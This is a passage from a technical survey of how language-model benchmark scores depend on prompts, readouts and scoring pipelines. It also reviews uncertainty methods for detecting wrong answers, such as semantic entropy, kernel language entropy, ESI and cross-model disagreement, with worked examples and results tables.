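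When all seven models are included, the judged correlations rise to between 0.90 and 0.95. This is a less demanding test, because the three proprietary models score higher than the open ones on ARC-Challenge, and a change of template would have to shift scores a lot to put an open model above them.

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artifact of evaluation. The evidence is strong for average accuracy on ARC-Challenge. But on the multiple-choice tests they switched from probabilities to written text and from a fixed rule to a judge at the same time, so the comparison can't show which change mattered more. The MATH results partly separate the two, because both methods scored written replies there. The fixed rule used algebra software to recognize equivalent expressions, and the rank correlation was 0.96 with either method, so a judge isn't necessary when a rule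 can recognize different forms of the same answer.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) examined only written replies. It collected 140,000 of them from four models on seven tasks, asking for answers in five layouts, and found that differences in accuracy depended strongly on whether software could parse the reply. Part of this link is automatic if the software counts every reply it can't parse as wrong. Even so, the link means a layout can lower a model's score without making its answers worse.

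### Answers that still change

Hua and colleagues also had people grade the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark, each asked with all 12 templates. Gemma 2 answered the multiple-choice questions, and GPT-4.1 mini answered the others. The table shows how often all 12 replies to a question got the same verdict, whether right or wrong.

| Benchmark | Questions with the same verdict under every template |
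|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 86% |
| OpenBookQA | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 66% |
| MATH | 68% |
| SimpleQA | 88% |

On GPQA Diamond, 24 of the 50 questions got a right answer under at least one template and a wrong answer under another. Random sampling can't explain this, because the models always chose the most probable next token. Average accuracy can stay almost constant while individual answers change, since switching templates may correct about as many answers as it makes wrong. These changes matter to a user who relies on a single answer, though a developer who only wants to rank models can ignore them.

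Unanimity is a strict standard, because one different verdict out of 12 breaks it. With only 50 questions, the true figure for GPQA Diamond could also be anywhere from about 38% to 66%. Still, Hua and colleagues' description of the variation as minimal doesn't fit this benchmark. Gemma 2's answers changed least often on ARC-Challenge, where it was right about 90% of the time, and most often on the hardest test. This pattern would be expected if some of the instability came from uncertainty about content, which no scoring rule can remove.

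### When the first token and the text disagree

In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often two readouts give different answers to the same question, which average scores don't show. For each question, they compared the option letter that had the highest first-token probability with the choice in the full written reply. They tested six instruction-tuned models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU and on 414 questions about public issues from OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions.

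On the opinion questions, the two differed up to 66% of the time for Llama 2 7B. The table gives the results on MMLU, where the instruction asked for a single letter. The figures for Gemma 7B come from a second study, *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024).

| Model | Mismatch | Accuracy by first token | Accuracy by text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 56.8% | 30.2% | 50.8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 51.4% | 34.9% | 41.0% |
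| Llama 2 13B | 35.3% | 40.2% | 47.6% |
| Llama 2 70B | 13.2% | 53.9% | 55.6% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.2% | 53.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 9.0% | 65.9% | 66.3% |

When two readouts give different answers to a question, the difference affects accuracy only if exactly one of the answers is right. This is why Llama 2 7B's accuracy differs by only 6 points between readouts even though its answers differ on half the questions. So a small accuracy gap is poor evidence that two readouts agree.

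Some mismatches occur because the reply opens with a word such as "Sure", and others because the model refuses to answer. Llama 2 7B refused about half of the opinion questions under some instructions, but its first-token probabilities still favored one of the letters. An experimenter who reads only those probabilities would record an opinion where a user would see a refusal. The model also refused every MMLU question in the category "moral scenarios", so it scored zero when graded on its text and much higher when graded on its first-token probabilities. Scoring the text is the right way to predict what a user will read, but the probabilities may contain information about the model's knowledge that a refusal hides.

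Firmer instructions to begin with a letter usually reduced the mismatch between first-token probabilities and written answers but didn't eliminate it. Adding an example of the answer format often made it worse. When the prompt contained a dummy question followed by "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token probabilities favored C on about 85% of the opinion questions, compared with 32% when the prompt only asked it to start with a letter. Its written choices were more evenly distributed, so the example had apparently raised the probability of the token "C" without making the model more likely to choose option C.

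In the second study, the researchers altered MMLU questions by adding typos, swapping letters or words, and reordering the options. They measured how much the chosen answer varied by computing its entropy in bits. For Gemma 7B, reordering the options gave an entropy of 0.87 when the answer was read from first-token probabilities and 0.56 when it was read from the text, while typos gave 0.60 and 0.40. For Mistral 7B, whose two readouts seldom disagreed, reordering gave 0.52 with both. Text answers were also less biased toward particular letters than first-token probabilities corrected with PriDe, but only for the two models whose readouts disagreed more than 50% of the time.

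Gemma usually begins its reply with "Answer:", so Wang and colleagues also tried reading the letter from the third token. This helped slightly, but the text answer was still more stable, so reading the wrong position is only part of the problem.

However, more stable answers don't always reflect better knowledge. When the first study reordered the options of opinion questions, Llama 2 7B's answers had an entropy of 1.19 when read from the first token and 0.41 when read from the text. Llama 2 7B's frequent refusals may account for some of the difference, since a model that refuses every time has an entropy of zero.

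### When either readout can fail

More recent models follow instructions better, and the two readouts usually give similar scores, but sometimes the scores differ greatly. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, audited eight cybersecurity benchmarks. On RedSage-Bench, which has 30,000 multiple-choice questions, they scored eight open models by the log probabilities of the options and by the answers the models wrote. They later reran the benchmark with standardized prompts, enough room for a full reply, and a judge model to read the answers. The last column shows the average score across the five tasks in that rerun.

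| Model | Log probability | Written answer | Standardized run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4 31B | 86.6% | 45.7% | 86.9% |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 59.2% | 85.9% | 87.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 26.7% | 25.5% | 84.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.8% | 85.1% | 85.1% |

Across all eight models, the median gap between the first two columns was 2.8 points. For Gemma-4, the log probabilities were close to the standardized result and the written answers were far too low, while for Qwen3.6 it was the other way round. For GPT-OSS, the two scores differed by about a point but were both almost 60 points below the standardized result, so agreement between two readouts doesn't guarantee that either is right.

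Several of the failures had simple causes. Qwen3.6 scored 0% until Berriche and colleagues removed a rule in the benchmark's original software that stopped every reply at the first line break. The model writes out its reasoning before it answers, so the rule cut off its replies before they reached an answer. Its low log-probability score may have a related cause, because that readout measures the options' probabilities before the model has reasoned.

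On another benchmark, CyberMetric, the prompt specified the format "ANSWER: X". Gemma-4 often copied the X instead of replacing it with the letter of its choice, and scored 4%. With a standardized prompt, it scored 95%. The original replies with a copied X contained no answer for a judge to recover.

In other cases the reply contained the answer, but the scoring software missed it. The replies of Primus-Merged, a model specialized in cybersecurity, scored 0.3% when they had to match the right letter exactly and 80.0% when they only had to begin with it. Scoring software can also inflate a model's score. On a task about classifying software weaknesses, the scoring software could read only two of Gemma-4's 1,000 replies. The reported score was 100% because both were correct and the benchmark left out the rest.

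An experimenter can catch many of these errors by reporting the share of unreadable replies next to the accuracy. With log probabilities, the experimenter can instead report the total probability assigned to the answer choices. Berriche and colleagues couldn't use log probabilities for GPT-5.4 or Claude Sonnet 4.6 because the services they used didn't supply them.

### Certainty about how to begin

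The first token of a model's long reply can have a very high probability for reasons that have little to do with the answer. Kim and No (2026), in *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration*, examined this in written solutions to mathematics problems, which usually begin with a word such as "First", "Let" or "To". For each problem, they found the 20 most probable first tokens, made the model begin with a particular one, let it finish normally, and checked the final answer. These are their results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

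| Model | Probability of top opening | Probability of 20th opening | Accuracy with top opening | Accuracy with 20th opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma4-31B-it | 0.995 | 0.0000003 | 96.7% | 96.6% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.974 | 0.000004 | 96.4% | 90.1% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 0.773 | 0.00000005 | 92.5% | 90.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 0.653 | 0.00001 | 87.7% | 85.4% |

Gemma4-31B-it, the instruction-tuned version of the model, gave its most probable opening about three million times the probability of the 20th, yet both led to the right answer equally often. The probability of 0.995 therefore reflects almost entirely certainty about form. It happens to be close to the model's accuracy, but for Qwen2.5-7B the same measure would give 65% confidence for answers that are right 88% of the time.

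Training may explain this. In the reinforcement learning that Kim and No studied, a correct solution receives one reward, which the training algorithm applies to every token, including the first. A common opening appears in many correct solutions simply because it is common, so it is rewarded often and becomes more common still. In their experiments, the probability of the most likely opening rose steadily during training.

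The base version of Gemma-4 had a less concentrated distribution, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% with the top opening to 55.3% with the 20th. Its opening probabilities therefore carried some information about correctness that was lost in the instruction-tuned version. Kim and No point out that this comparison can't show which stage of training caused the loss.

A solution's opening can affect its meaning as well as its form. When the researchers removed the first token and compared the rest, solutions that began with different tokens still varied more in meaning than ordinary samples did. Whether these solutions belong to the same meaning class depends on whether the user wants only the final number or also the method. Because the experiment compares different openings for the same problems, it doesn't show whether a model is less certain how to begin when a problem is hard. If it is, uncertainty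 about the first token could still help identify likely errors.

### Using paraphrases to measure uncertainty

If an answer depends on wording that shouldn't matter, the dependence is itself a sign of uncertainty. To measure it, one can ask the same question in several equivalent ways and apply the formula that separated the effects of option order:

H(averaged answer) = average H(answer in one wording) + I(answer; wording)

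The first term on the right is the model's uncertainty within a single wording, and the second is the part that depends on which wording the user chooses. Here are four invented models, each asked for the capital of France in two ways. The entropies are in bits and are calculated over meanings.

| Model | First wording | Second wording | Total | Within a wording | Between wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
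| 1 | Paris 0.90, Lyon 0.10 | Paris 0.60, Lyon 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.09 |
| 2 | Paris 0.95, Lyon 0.05 | Paris 0.05, Lyon 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 3 | Paris 0.50, Lyon 0.50 | Paris 0.50, Lyon 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | "Paris" 1.00 | "It's Paris" 1.00 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model 2 gives a different city when the wording of the prompt changes. Someone who sampled 20 replies to the first wording would get Paris about 19 times and conclude that the model was confident, because the problem appears only when the prompt is paraphrased. Sampling replies to one wording is enough to detect model 3's uncertainty, which is the same under both wordings. Model 4 gives the same answer to both wordings but phrases it differently. Its between-wordings term would be 1 bit if it were computed over strings, so the replies have to be grouped by meaning first.

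Model 1 is the hardest to interpret. It favors Paris under both wordings, but with a review threshold of 0.8, a human would review only one of the two answers. The shift could reflect weak knowledge of the fact, or the second wording could have changed how the model turns its knowledge into probabilities. A change in the answer's meaning is stronger evidence of content uncertainty than a change in probability alone.

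Experiments that reword the prompt assume that the paraphrases are equivalent. The capital of the Netherlands is Amsterdam, but its seat of government is The Hague. If a paraphrase replaced "capital" with "seat of government", a model that answered both questions correctly would look unstable.

### A method that measures the shift

Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ESI*, turned this idea into an uncertainty score that doesn't require comparing answers. The model first answers the original question. The researchers then make several variants of the question, either by having another model paraphrase it or by deleting single characters from some of the longer words. They place the original answer after each variant and measure how much the model's next-token probabilities change at every position in that answer. The score is

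ESI = average of [H(p) × D(p, q)]

D(p, q) = √(½ Σ (√p − √q)²)

Here *p* is the distribution over the next token after the original question, and *q* is the distribution at the same position after the variant. The average is over all positions and variants. D is the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that have no possible tokens in common. If we treat each city in the table as a single token, the distance between the distributions for the two wordings is 0.26 for model 1 and 0.75 for model 2. Multiplying by H(p), the entropy of the original distribution, reduces the influence of positions where one token has nearly all the probability.

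Li and colleagues used the score to predict which answers were wrong on five datasets. SciQ contains science questions, CoQA has questions about a supplied passage, and many questions in AmbigQA and TruthfulQA have several correct answers. The table shows the AUROC, averaged over four models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. SAR is a sampling method that gives more weight to the relevant parts of the replies.

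| Method | SciQ | TriviaQA | CoQA | AmbigQA | TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| SAR | 0.73 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| ESI, deleted characters | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| ESI, paraphrases | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

The improvement over SAR is modest but fairly consistent. The method is also fast, because the model only reprocesses an existing answer instead of writing new ones. With Llama 3 8B, the version that deletes characters took 0.07 seconds per TriviaQA question, compared with 0.30 for semantic entropy. The paraphrasing version needs a second model, and Li and colleagues left it out of the timing.

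Replacing a word in the question with its opposite made the score much worse at predicting errors. This supports the paper's claim that the variants must preserve the question's meaning. Two automatic checks classified more than 90% of the ordinary variants as equivalent to the original, so a few may still have changed the meaning.

The gains on AmbigQA and TruthfulQA are probably larger because ESI can separate harmless variety in a model's answers from ignorance. Semantic entropy is high when a model divides its probability among several right answers, such as the eight desert animals, but the ESI score is zero if rewording the question doesn't change that division.

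But the score doesn't separate wording from content. It compares tokens, so if a paraphrase makes the model more likely to begin with "It's" instead of "Paris", the distance grows just as it would if "Lyon" had become more likely. Li and colleagues present the score as an estimate of epistemic uncertainty, assuming that an ideal model would respond the same way to every equivalent question. An ideal model could still adapt its phrasing to the user's without any change in its uncertainty about the answer.

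Weighting by entropy can also nearly hide a confident reversal, which is one of the errors a paraphrase test should catch. Suppose a model gives Paris a probability of 0.999 in the original wording and 0.001 in another. The distance is 0.97, but the entropy of the original distribution is only 0.008 (using natural logarithms), so their product is about 0.008. Model 1, which never changes its preferred answer, gets 0.08. Like semantic entropy, the method also misses an error that the model always repeats.

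### Checking the judge

Comparing the answers themselves would catch the reversal, but a person or a model must then judge whether two replies agree. Even multiple-choice replies can be hard for software to read. Wang and colleagues tested ways of extracting the chosen option from replies to opinion questions. String matching was right 55% of the time. A Mistral model was right 35% of the time with no examples and 72% with four, and a model of the same kind trained on about 1,000 labeled replies was right 99% of the time. With the weaker tools, much of the apparent disagreement between first tokens and text would have come from misreading the text.

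Hua and colleagues' judge decided whether each reply was correct, which can hide changes in the answer. If the correct answer is Paris and a model outputs Rome under one template and London under another, the judge marks both wrong. It also gives "Paris" and "probably Paris" the same verdict if it ignores hedges. Researchers measuring the stability of answers should therefore compare the replies with each other as well as with the correct answer.

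Judges can also add instability. Hua and colleagues scored the ARC-Challenge results with a second judge, GPT-4o mini. For six of the seven models, the standard deviation across templates differed by no more than 0.2 percentage points between the judges. For Gemini 2.0 Flash, the standard deviation was 0.5 points when GPT-4o mini was the judge and 2.0 points when Gemini judged its own answers. Most of the 2.0 points must therefore come from the judging.

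Small grading errors distort results for individual questions more than they distort averages. Suppose a judge gives the wrong verdict 2% of the time, at random, and a model's answer to a question never changes. The chance that all 12 verdicts are right is 0.98 to the 12th power, or 78%. The judge would therefore make about 22% of stable questions look unstable, but would change average accuracy by at most 2 points. Mistakes by human markers could have lowered the 52% on GPQA Diamond in the same way, although Hua and colleagues settled disagreements by majority vote.

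Berriche and colleagues recommend fixing the judge model, its prompt and its settings, and storing the original replies so others can score them again. It also helps to give the judge the same reply several times, along with a few rewordings. The share of verdicts that change is an estimate of how much instability the judge adds.

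## Benchmarks of methods that group sampled answers by meaning

A judge that can tell whether two replies agree can also sort a set of replies into meaning classes. The more evenly the replies spread over those classes, the higher the estimate of the model's content uncertainty. Since 2023, researchers have built several uncertainty scores on this idea. They usually test a score by how well it predicts which of a model's answers are wrong, and report the result as an AUROC.

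### Semantic entropy on ten answers

Kuhn and colleagues published the first algorithm for semantic entropy. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, revised it and tested it on longer answers. It has five steps:

1. Ask the model the same question several times, usually ten, with enough randomness for the answers to vary.
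2. Take a new answer and an earlier one, put the question in front of both, and have a second model decide whether each implies the other.
3. If the implication holds in both directions, add the new answer to the earlier one's class. If this fails for every existing class, start a new one.
4. Add up the probabilities of the strings in each class, and rescale the totals to sum to one.
5. Calculate the entropy of the rescaled totals.

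Suppose we ask a model for the capital of Australia and it gives these ten answers, in order: "Canberra", "The capital of Australia is Canberra", "Canberra", "It's Canberra", "Sydney", "Canberra", "The capital of Australia is Canberra", "It's Sydney", "Canberra" and "Melbourne". The probabilities in the table are invented.

| String | Times sampled | Probability | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 4 | 0.36 | Canberra |
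| The capital of Australia is Canberra | 2 | 0.18 | Canberra |
| It's Canberra | 1 | 0.06 | Canberra |
| Sydney | 1 | 0.12 | Sydney |
| It's Sydney | 1 | 0.04 | Sydney |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.04 | Melbourne |

The algorithm compares each new answer only with the first member of each class, because anything equivalent to one member should be equivalent to all of them. Here that takes 11 comparisons instead of the 45 possible pairs. This shortcut relies on the second model judging equivalence consistently. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge that the model makes some mistakes, so the classes can depend on the order of the answers.

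The class totals are 0.60, 0.16 and 0.04, which rescale to 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05. Their entropy is 0.69, using natural logarithms. The same calculation over the six separate strings gives 1.47, so slightly more than half of the string entropy comes from wording.

A second version of the method counts answers instead of using the model's token probabilities. If seven of the ten sampled answers mean Canberra, two mean Sydney and one means Melbourne, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and their entropy is 0.80. Farquhar and colleagues found that the two versions performed about equally well. A share of 0.7 in either version doesn't guarantee that the answer is right 70% of the time.

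Small details of the calculation can change the result considerably. "Canberra" was sampled four times, but its probability should enter the sum only once. If the software adds the probability of each repeated string every time it appears, the Canberra class gets a share of 0.90 and the entropy falls to 0.37. The formula in the 2023 paper averages the negative log probabilities of the classes with equal weights. Kuhn and colleagues call this an unbiased estimate of the entropy, but it gives 1.85 in the example because Melbourne gets as much weight as Canberra. The 2024 version weights each class by its probability.

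Farquhar and colleagues also replace each string's log probability with its average per token, so that long answers don't get tiny weights. The results are not true probabilities, and a class total could exceed one without the rescaling in step 4.

### Early gains over plain entropy

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT models, a family of base models from 2022. On the largest, with 30 billion parameters, it had an AUROC of 0.83 on TriviaQA and 0.77 on CoQA, compared with 0.80 and 0.75 for length-normalized entropy. The ten answers to a TriviaQA question fell into an average of 3.9 classes when the model was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. Counting the classes alone gave an AUROC of 0.79, so whether the answers differ in meaning at all provides much of the signal.

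Farquhar and colleagues asked models to answer in a complete sentence, which leaves more room for different wordings. They tested six models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families on five datasets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology, web searches and school mathematics. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and dataset, the AUROC was 0.790 for semantic entropy, 0.691 for plain entropy and 0.698 for P(True), a method in which the model is given its sampled answers and asked whether the main one is true.

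The gain of 0.10 is several times the gain Kuhn and colleagues found. This is consistent with grouping helping most when wording varies, but the studies also differed in other ways. In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues used DeBERTa as the second model, a small classifier trained on pairs of sentences that people had labeled as entailment, contradiction or neither. Farquhar and colleagues mostly prompted GPT-3.5 instead, because its judgments agreed well with people's.

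The grouping is also less accurate when answers are unintelligible. Kuhn and colleagues compared DeBERTa's classifications with their own labels for 300 answers from each dataset and found that more than 92% were correct. When they raised the sampling temperature to 1.5, many answers became nonsensical combinations of words from the prompt. Grouping accuracy fell to 61%, and plain entropy predicted errors better than semantic entropy did.

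Longer text needs an extra stage, because samples can mention different facts even when the model is certain of all of them. Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 divide biographies of 21 little-known people into 150 claims, of which 45 were false. For each claim, GPT-4 wrote six questions that the claim might answer, then answered each question three more times. The average semantic entropy over the six questions predicted false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true. The weakest step was writing the questions, which sometimes didn't ask about the claim's main point.

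### Graded similarity instead of classes

In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, Llama 2 70B gave the launch date of a television service as 1998 in one answer and as 1 October 1998 in others. The algorithm put the year and the full date in separate classes and computed a high semantic entropy, although the difference probably didn't matter to the person asking.

Instead of forcing a choice between same and different, Nikitin, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Kernel Language Entropy*, measure how similar the answers are. For each pair, an entailment classifier checks both directions. Each direction earns 1 point for entailment, 0.5 if neither answer bears on the other, and 0 for contradiction. The year and the full date would score 1.5 out of 2, since the date implies the year but not the reverse. If W is the matrix of these scores and D is a diagonal matrix of its row totals, the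 method calculates

K = e^(−t(D − W))

The constant t controls how far similarity spreads through chains of related answers. The eigenvalues of K are never negative, and they sum to one when K is rescaled so that its diagonal sums to one. They can therefore replace the probabilities in the entropy formula, which gives the von Neumann entropy, −Σ λ log λ.

A simpler matrix, for two answers with similarity *s*, shows the effect. It has ½ on the diagonal and *s*/2 elsewhere, so its eigenvalues are (1 + *s*)/2 and (1 − *s*)/2. The entropy is 0.69 if the answers have nothing in common, 0.56 if *s* is 0.5, and zero if they are the same.

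Semantic entropy is the special case in which the matrix has one block per class and zeros elsewhere. If a class has *m* answers and a total probability of *p*, every entry in its block is *p*/*m*. Each block then has a single nonzero eigenvalue, *p*, so the entropy of the eigenvalues equals the semantic entropy.

Nikitin and colleagues tested 12 models on five datasets, and kernel language entropy did better overall than the earlier methods. BioASQ has biomedical questions, NQ has questions from web searches, SQuAD has general knowledge questions, and SVAMP has school mathematics problems. These are the AUROCs for Llama 2 70B Chat, with standard errors of 0.02 to 0.04.

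| Method | BioASQ | NQ | SQuAD | SVAMP | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain entropy | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.77 |
| P(True) | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.84 |

For this model, P(True) performed about as well except on TriviaQA. Farquhar and colleagues had noticed that P(True) seemed to improve with model size, so a capable model may be able to judge its own sampled answers without a separate classifier.

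Graded similarity can also understate uncertainty about content. Nikitin and colleagues illustrate their method with a model whose answers include "Kolmogorov" and "Laplace", and they treat the similarity between these answers as a reason for lower uncertainty. Both men were mathematicians, but if the question is who proved a certain theorem, a model that alternates between the two names is uncertain about the answer itself.

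### Likely answers instead of random ones

Short sampled answers often repeat. In *Don't Throw Away Your Beams*, Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues (2026) drew ten answers from Gemma 3 4B to each of 2,000 TriviaQA questions, and 30% to 50% of the answers with two to four tokens were duplicates. Repeats waste computation, and a second set of ten could give a noticeably different score.

Their alternative is beam search, which builds several answers in parallel and keeps only the most probable ones after each token. It yields different strings with known probabilities. Rescaling those probabilities to sum to one gives weights *w*, and the uncertainty of the model's main answer *y* is

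U(y) = Σ w(b) × [1 − s(b, y)]

where *b* runs over the strings and *s* is a similarity between 0 and 1. In their illustration, a model is asked who sang "Thriller". Two of five random samples say Michael Jackson, for a confidence of 0.4. Beam search finds "Michael Jackson" with a probability of 0.39 and "M. Jackson" with 0.19, which add up to 0.58. The strings are all different but their meanings may not be, so the method still needs a good similarity measure.

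Fadeeva and colleagues argue that ten beams are sure to be more accurate than ten random samples if they cover more than 84.2% of the total probability, as they did for 22.7% of the TriviaQA questions. But the argument uses the largest possible sampling error where it needs the smallest. If the beams cover 85% and all agree with the main answer, while everything they leave out disagrees, the beam score is 0 instead of 0.15. Ten random samples would typically be off by only 0.11. Coverage above 10/11, or about 91%, would guarantee that the beams are more accurate.

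The experiments don't depend on this guarantee. Fadeeva and colleagues measured performance with the prediction-rejection ratio, which is 0 if a score is no better than random at choosing answers to reject and 1 if it is perfect. Beam search raised the ratio for the formula above, averaged over six datasets, in all six models they tested. For example, it rose from 0.505 to 0.543 for the base version of Llama 3.1 8B, but only from 0.477 to 0.478 for Qwen 3 8B. The benefit was clearest for very short answers and disappeared at about seven tokens. This may be because the most probable versions of a long answer differ mainly in minor words.

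Kuhn and colleagues had found the opposite, with an AUROC of 0.735 for a randomized form of beam search and 0.758 for ordinary sampling. Their beam answers were much less diverse than the ordinary samples, and their formula gave every class equal weight, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

### When the comparison confuses form with content

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* (Hoche, Guimard and Franchi, 2026) describes each of these methods as an operator, which compares every pair of answers and fills a matrix with the results, and an aggregator, which turns the matrix into one number. Semantic entropy and kernel language entropy use different aggregators but the same kind of operator, an entailment classifier. Some other methods use the cosine similarity between vectors that represent the answers. The vectors come either from a sentence encoder,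 a separate network trained to give related texts similar vectors, or from the hidden states of the model that wrote the answers.

Hoche and colleagues tested these operators on pairs of answers, knowing in advance whether both stated the same fact. In one test, they changed only the key fact, for example replacing "Charles Darwin" with "Alfred Wallace" in a sentence about *The Origin of Species*. One of the tests had 491 pairs and the others had 1,000. The last column of the table gives the score of a new operator that they trained.

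| Pair of answers | Same fact? | Operator | Average score | New operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same sentence, key fact changed | No | Sentence encoder | 0.91 | 0.45 |
| Different facts, same last four words | No | Hidden states | 0.87 | 0.35 |
| Shortest and longest right answers | Yes | Entailment | 0.29 | 0.80 |
| Full sentence and bare name | Yes | Entailment | 0.27 | 0.57 |

A cosine of 0.91 doesn't mean there is a 91% chance that two answers agree, so a high score alone doesn't prove much. The scores are useful only if pairs that state the same fact score higher than pairs that state different facts. The sentence encoder gave 0.91 to contradictory sentences but only 0.36 to a full sentence and the bare name it contained, so its scores clearly reflected form.

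The low entailment score is partly due to the strictness of the test. "Charles Darwin" doesn't imply that the book came out in 1859, so a strict test should separate it from a longer answer that includes the date. But the longer answer does imply the shorter one, and the score averages the two directions, so a reliable classifier would have scored at least 0.5. The actual score was lower, which means the classifier also missed many valid implications. For the biographies, Farquhar and colleagues had used a looser rule, which groups two answers if one implies the other and neither contradicts the other. That rule is less strict, but the classifier's mistakes would still affect it.

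To train a better operator, Hoche and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer each of 3,160 search questions ten times, and a larger model marked the answers right or wrong. They kept the 1,720 questions with at least two right answers and one wrong one. From each, they took two right answers, *a* and *p*, and a wrong one, *n*, and adjusted a sentence encoder to reduce

loss = max(0, s(a, n) − s(a, p) + 0.2)

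The loss is zero when the two right answers are closer to each other than to the wrong one by at least 0.2. Because all three answer the same question, they usually share a topic and much of their phrasing, so the encoder has to separate them by the facts they state. It reads the question with each answer and needs to process each answer only once. Comparing 20 answers took 0.03 to 0.04 seconds per question, while entailment took more than a second.

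Although its training never treats two wrong answers as equivalent, the encoder can still give a high similarity score to two sentences that make the same mistake. In the one example Hoche and colleagues report, it scored two sentences naming Madrid as the capital of France at 0.980 and two naming Paris at 0.975.

They then put the new operator into existing methods without changing the aggregators. They tested three language models on three datasets of text questions, and three vision-language models on three datasets of questions about images. These are the average AUROCs over the 18 combinations of model and dataset.

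| Method | Original | With the new operator |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, counts | 0.612 | 0.724 |
| Semantic entropy, probabilities | 0.610 | 0.726 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.677 | 0.756 |
| Kernel language entropy, other kernel | 0.682 | 0.756 |
| Eigenvalues of sentence similarities | 0.679 | 0.759 |
| Average token entropy of one answer | 0.640 | 0.678 |

The new operator improved results in 120 of 126 comparisons across seven original methods, including the hidden-state method. The best average rose from 0.68 to 0.76. Three of the six losses were for token entropy on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts, and three were for kernel language entropy on difficult image questions. The comparisons are not fully independent, because all seven methods used the same 18 sets of answers.

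Further tests support the explanation that the operator must learn to distinguish facts. With the eigenvalue method, the untrained encoder had an AUROC of 0.679, compared with 0.759 for the final encoder. Training without any wrong answers lowered the AUROC to 0.650. Training with wrong answers taken from other questions raised it only to 0.705, since topic alone often separates those answers from correct ones. Removing the question from the final encoder's input reduced its AUROC only slightly, to 0.742.

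The results of Hoche and colleagues support a weaker claim than their conclusion that the operator, not the aggregator, is the limiting factor. With the same entailment classifier, switching from semantic entropy to kernel language entropy raised the AUROC by about 0.07, nearly as much as then replacing the classifier did. The aggregator mattered less with the better operator, when all the semantic methods scored between 0.72 and 0.76. Part of the remaining gap came from the cutoff for putting two answers in one class. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.7 increased the AUROC of the count version from 0.724 to 0.751, which makes sense because contradictory sentences had an average similarity of 0.45, just below the original cutoff.

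The original methods also did unusually badly here. Semantic entropy had a lower AUROC than token entropy from a single answer, and on WebQuestions, a set of short factual questions, its AUROC was 0.488, slightly worse than guessing. Hoche and colleagues didn't limit the length or form of the answers, which makes grouping harder, and used a version of DeBERTa for every entailment test. They didn't compare their encoder with the GPT-3.5 instruction that Farquhar and colleagues preferred. The experiment therefore shows that a small trained encoder can beat common ready-made operators, but a large model with a good instruction might do as well, using more computation.

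The new operator improved the ranking of answers more consistently than it improved their calibration. Expected calibration error rose on four of the six datasets for the first version of kernel language entropy in the table.

### Errors that a model repeats

Even if answers are grouped perfectly by meaning, semantic entropy is zero when a model always repeats the same wrong answer. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this. They aim to detect what they call confabulations, which are wrong answers that are also arbitrary, meaning that another random sample could have given a different answer. When they asked a model for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib, it sometimes named the correct protein mutation and sometimes a different one. The method isn't meant to detect common misconceptions or systematic reasoning mistakes, but the wrong answers in their benchmarks include both.

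One response is to ask other models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, calculate three quantities:

within = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

total = 1 − average similarity between its answers and other models' answers

between = total − within

Suppose a model always answers Sydney, one of four other models agrees, and three always answer Canberra. If similarity is 1 for the same city and 0 otherwise, the within term is 0 and the total is 0.75. The total would flag an error that a score based only on the model's own answers would miss.

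Hamidieh and colleagues tested five instruction-tuned models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten tasks. They compared ten answers from one model with two from each of the five, so both methods used the same number of answers. Averaged over the models, the total had a higher AUROC than the within term on every task. The largest gains were 0.15 on HotpotQA, 0.14 on CoQA and 0.13 on translation from German. On SimpleQA, the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both since replaced by newer models.

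The between term was most useful when answers varied little within a model. Among the 5% of answers with the least such variation, it was significantly higher for wrong answers than for right ones. An earlier method by Xue and colleagues (2025), as Hamidieh and colleagues describe it, used a second model only when the first one's answers varied by an intermediate amount. This saves computation, but the method doesn't check for errors that the first model makes consistently.

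Disagreement doesn't show which model is wrong. If the first model had answered Canberra and three of the others had answered Sydney, the total would again be 0.75. If all five had learned the same misconception, it would be zero. The gains also tended to grow when the other model was larger and more capable, so some of the benefit probably comes from the other model answering correctly more often. This helps in practice, but it means the score measures more than the first model's own uncertainty.

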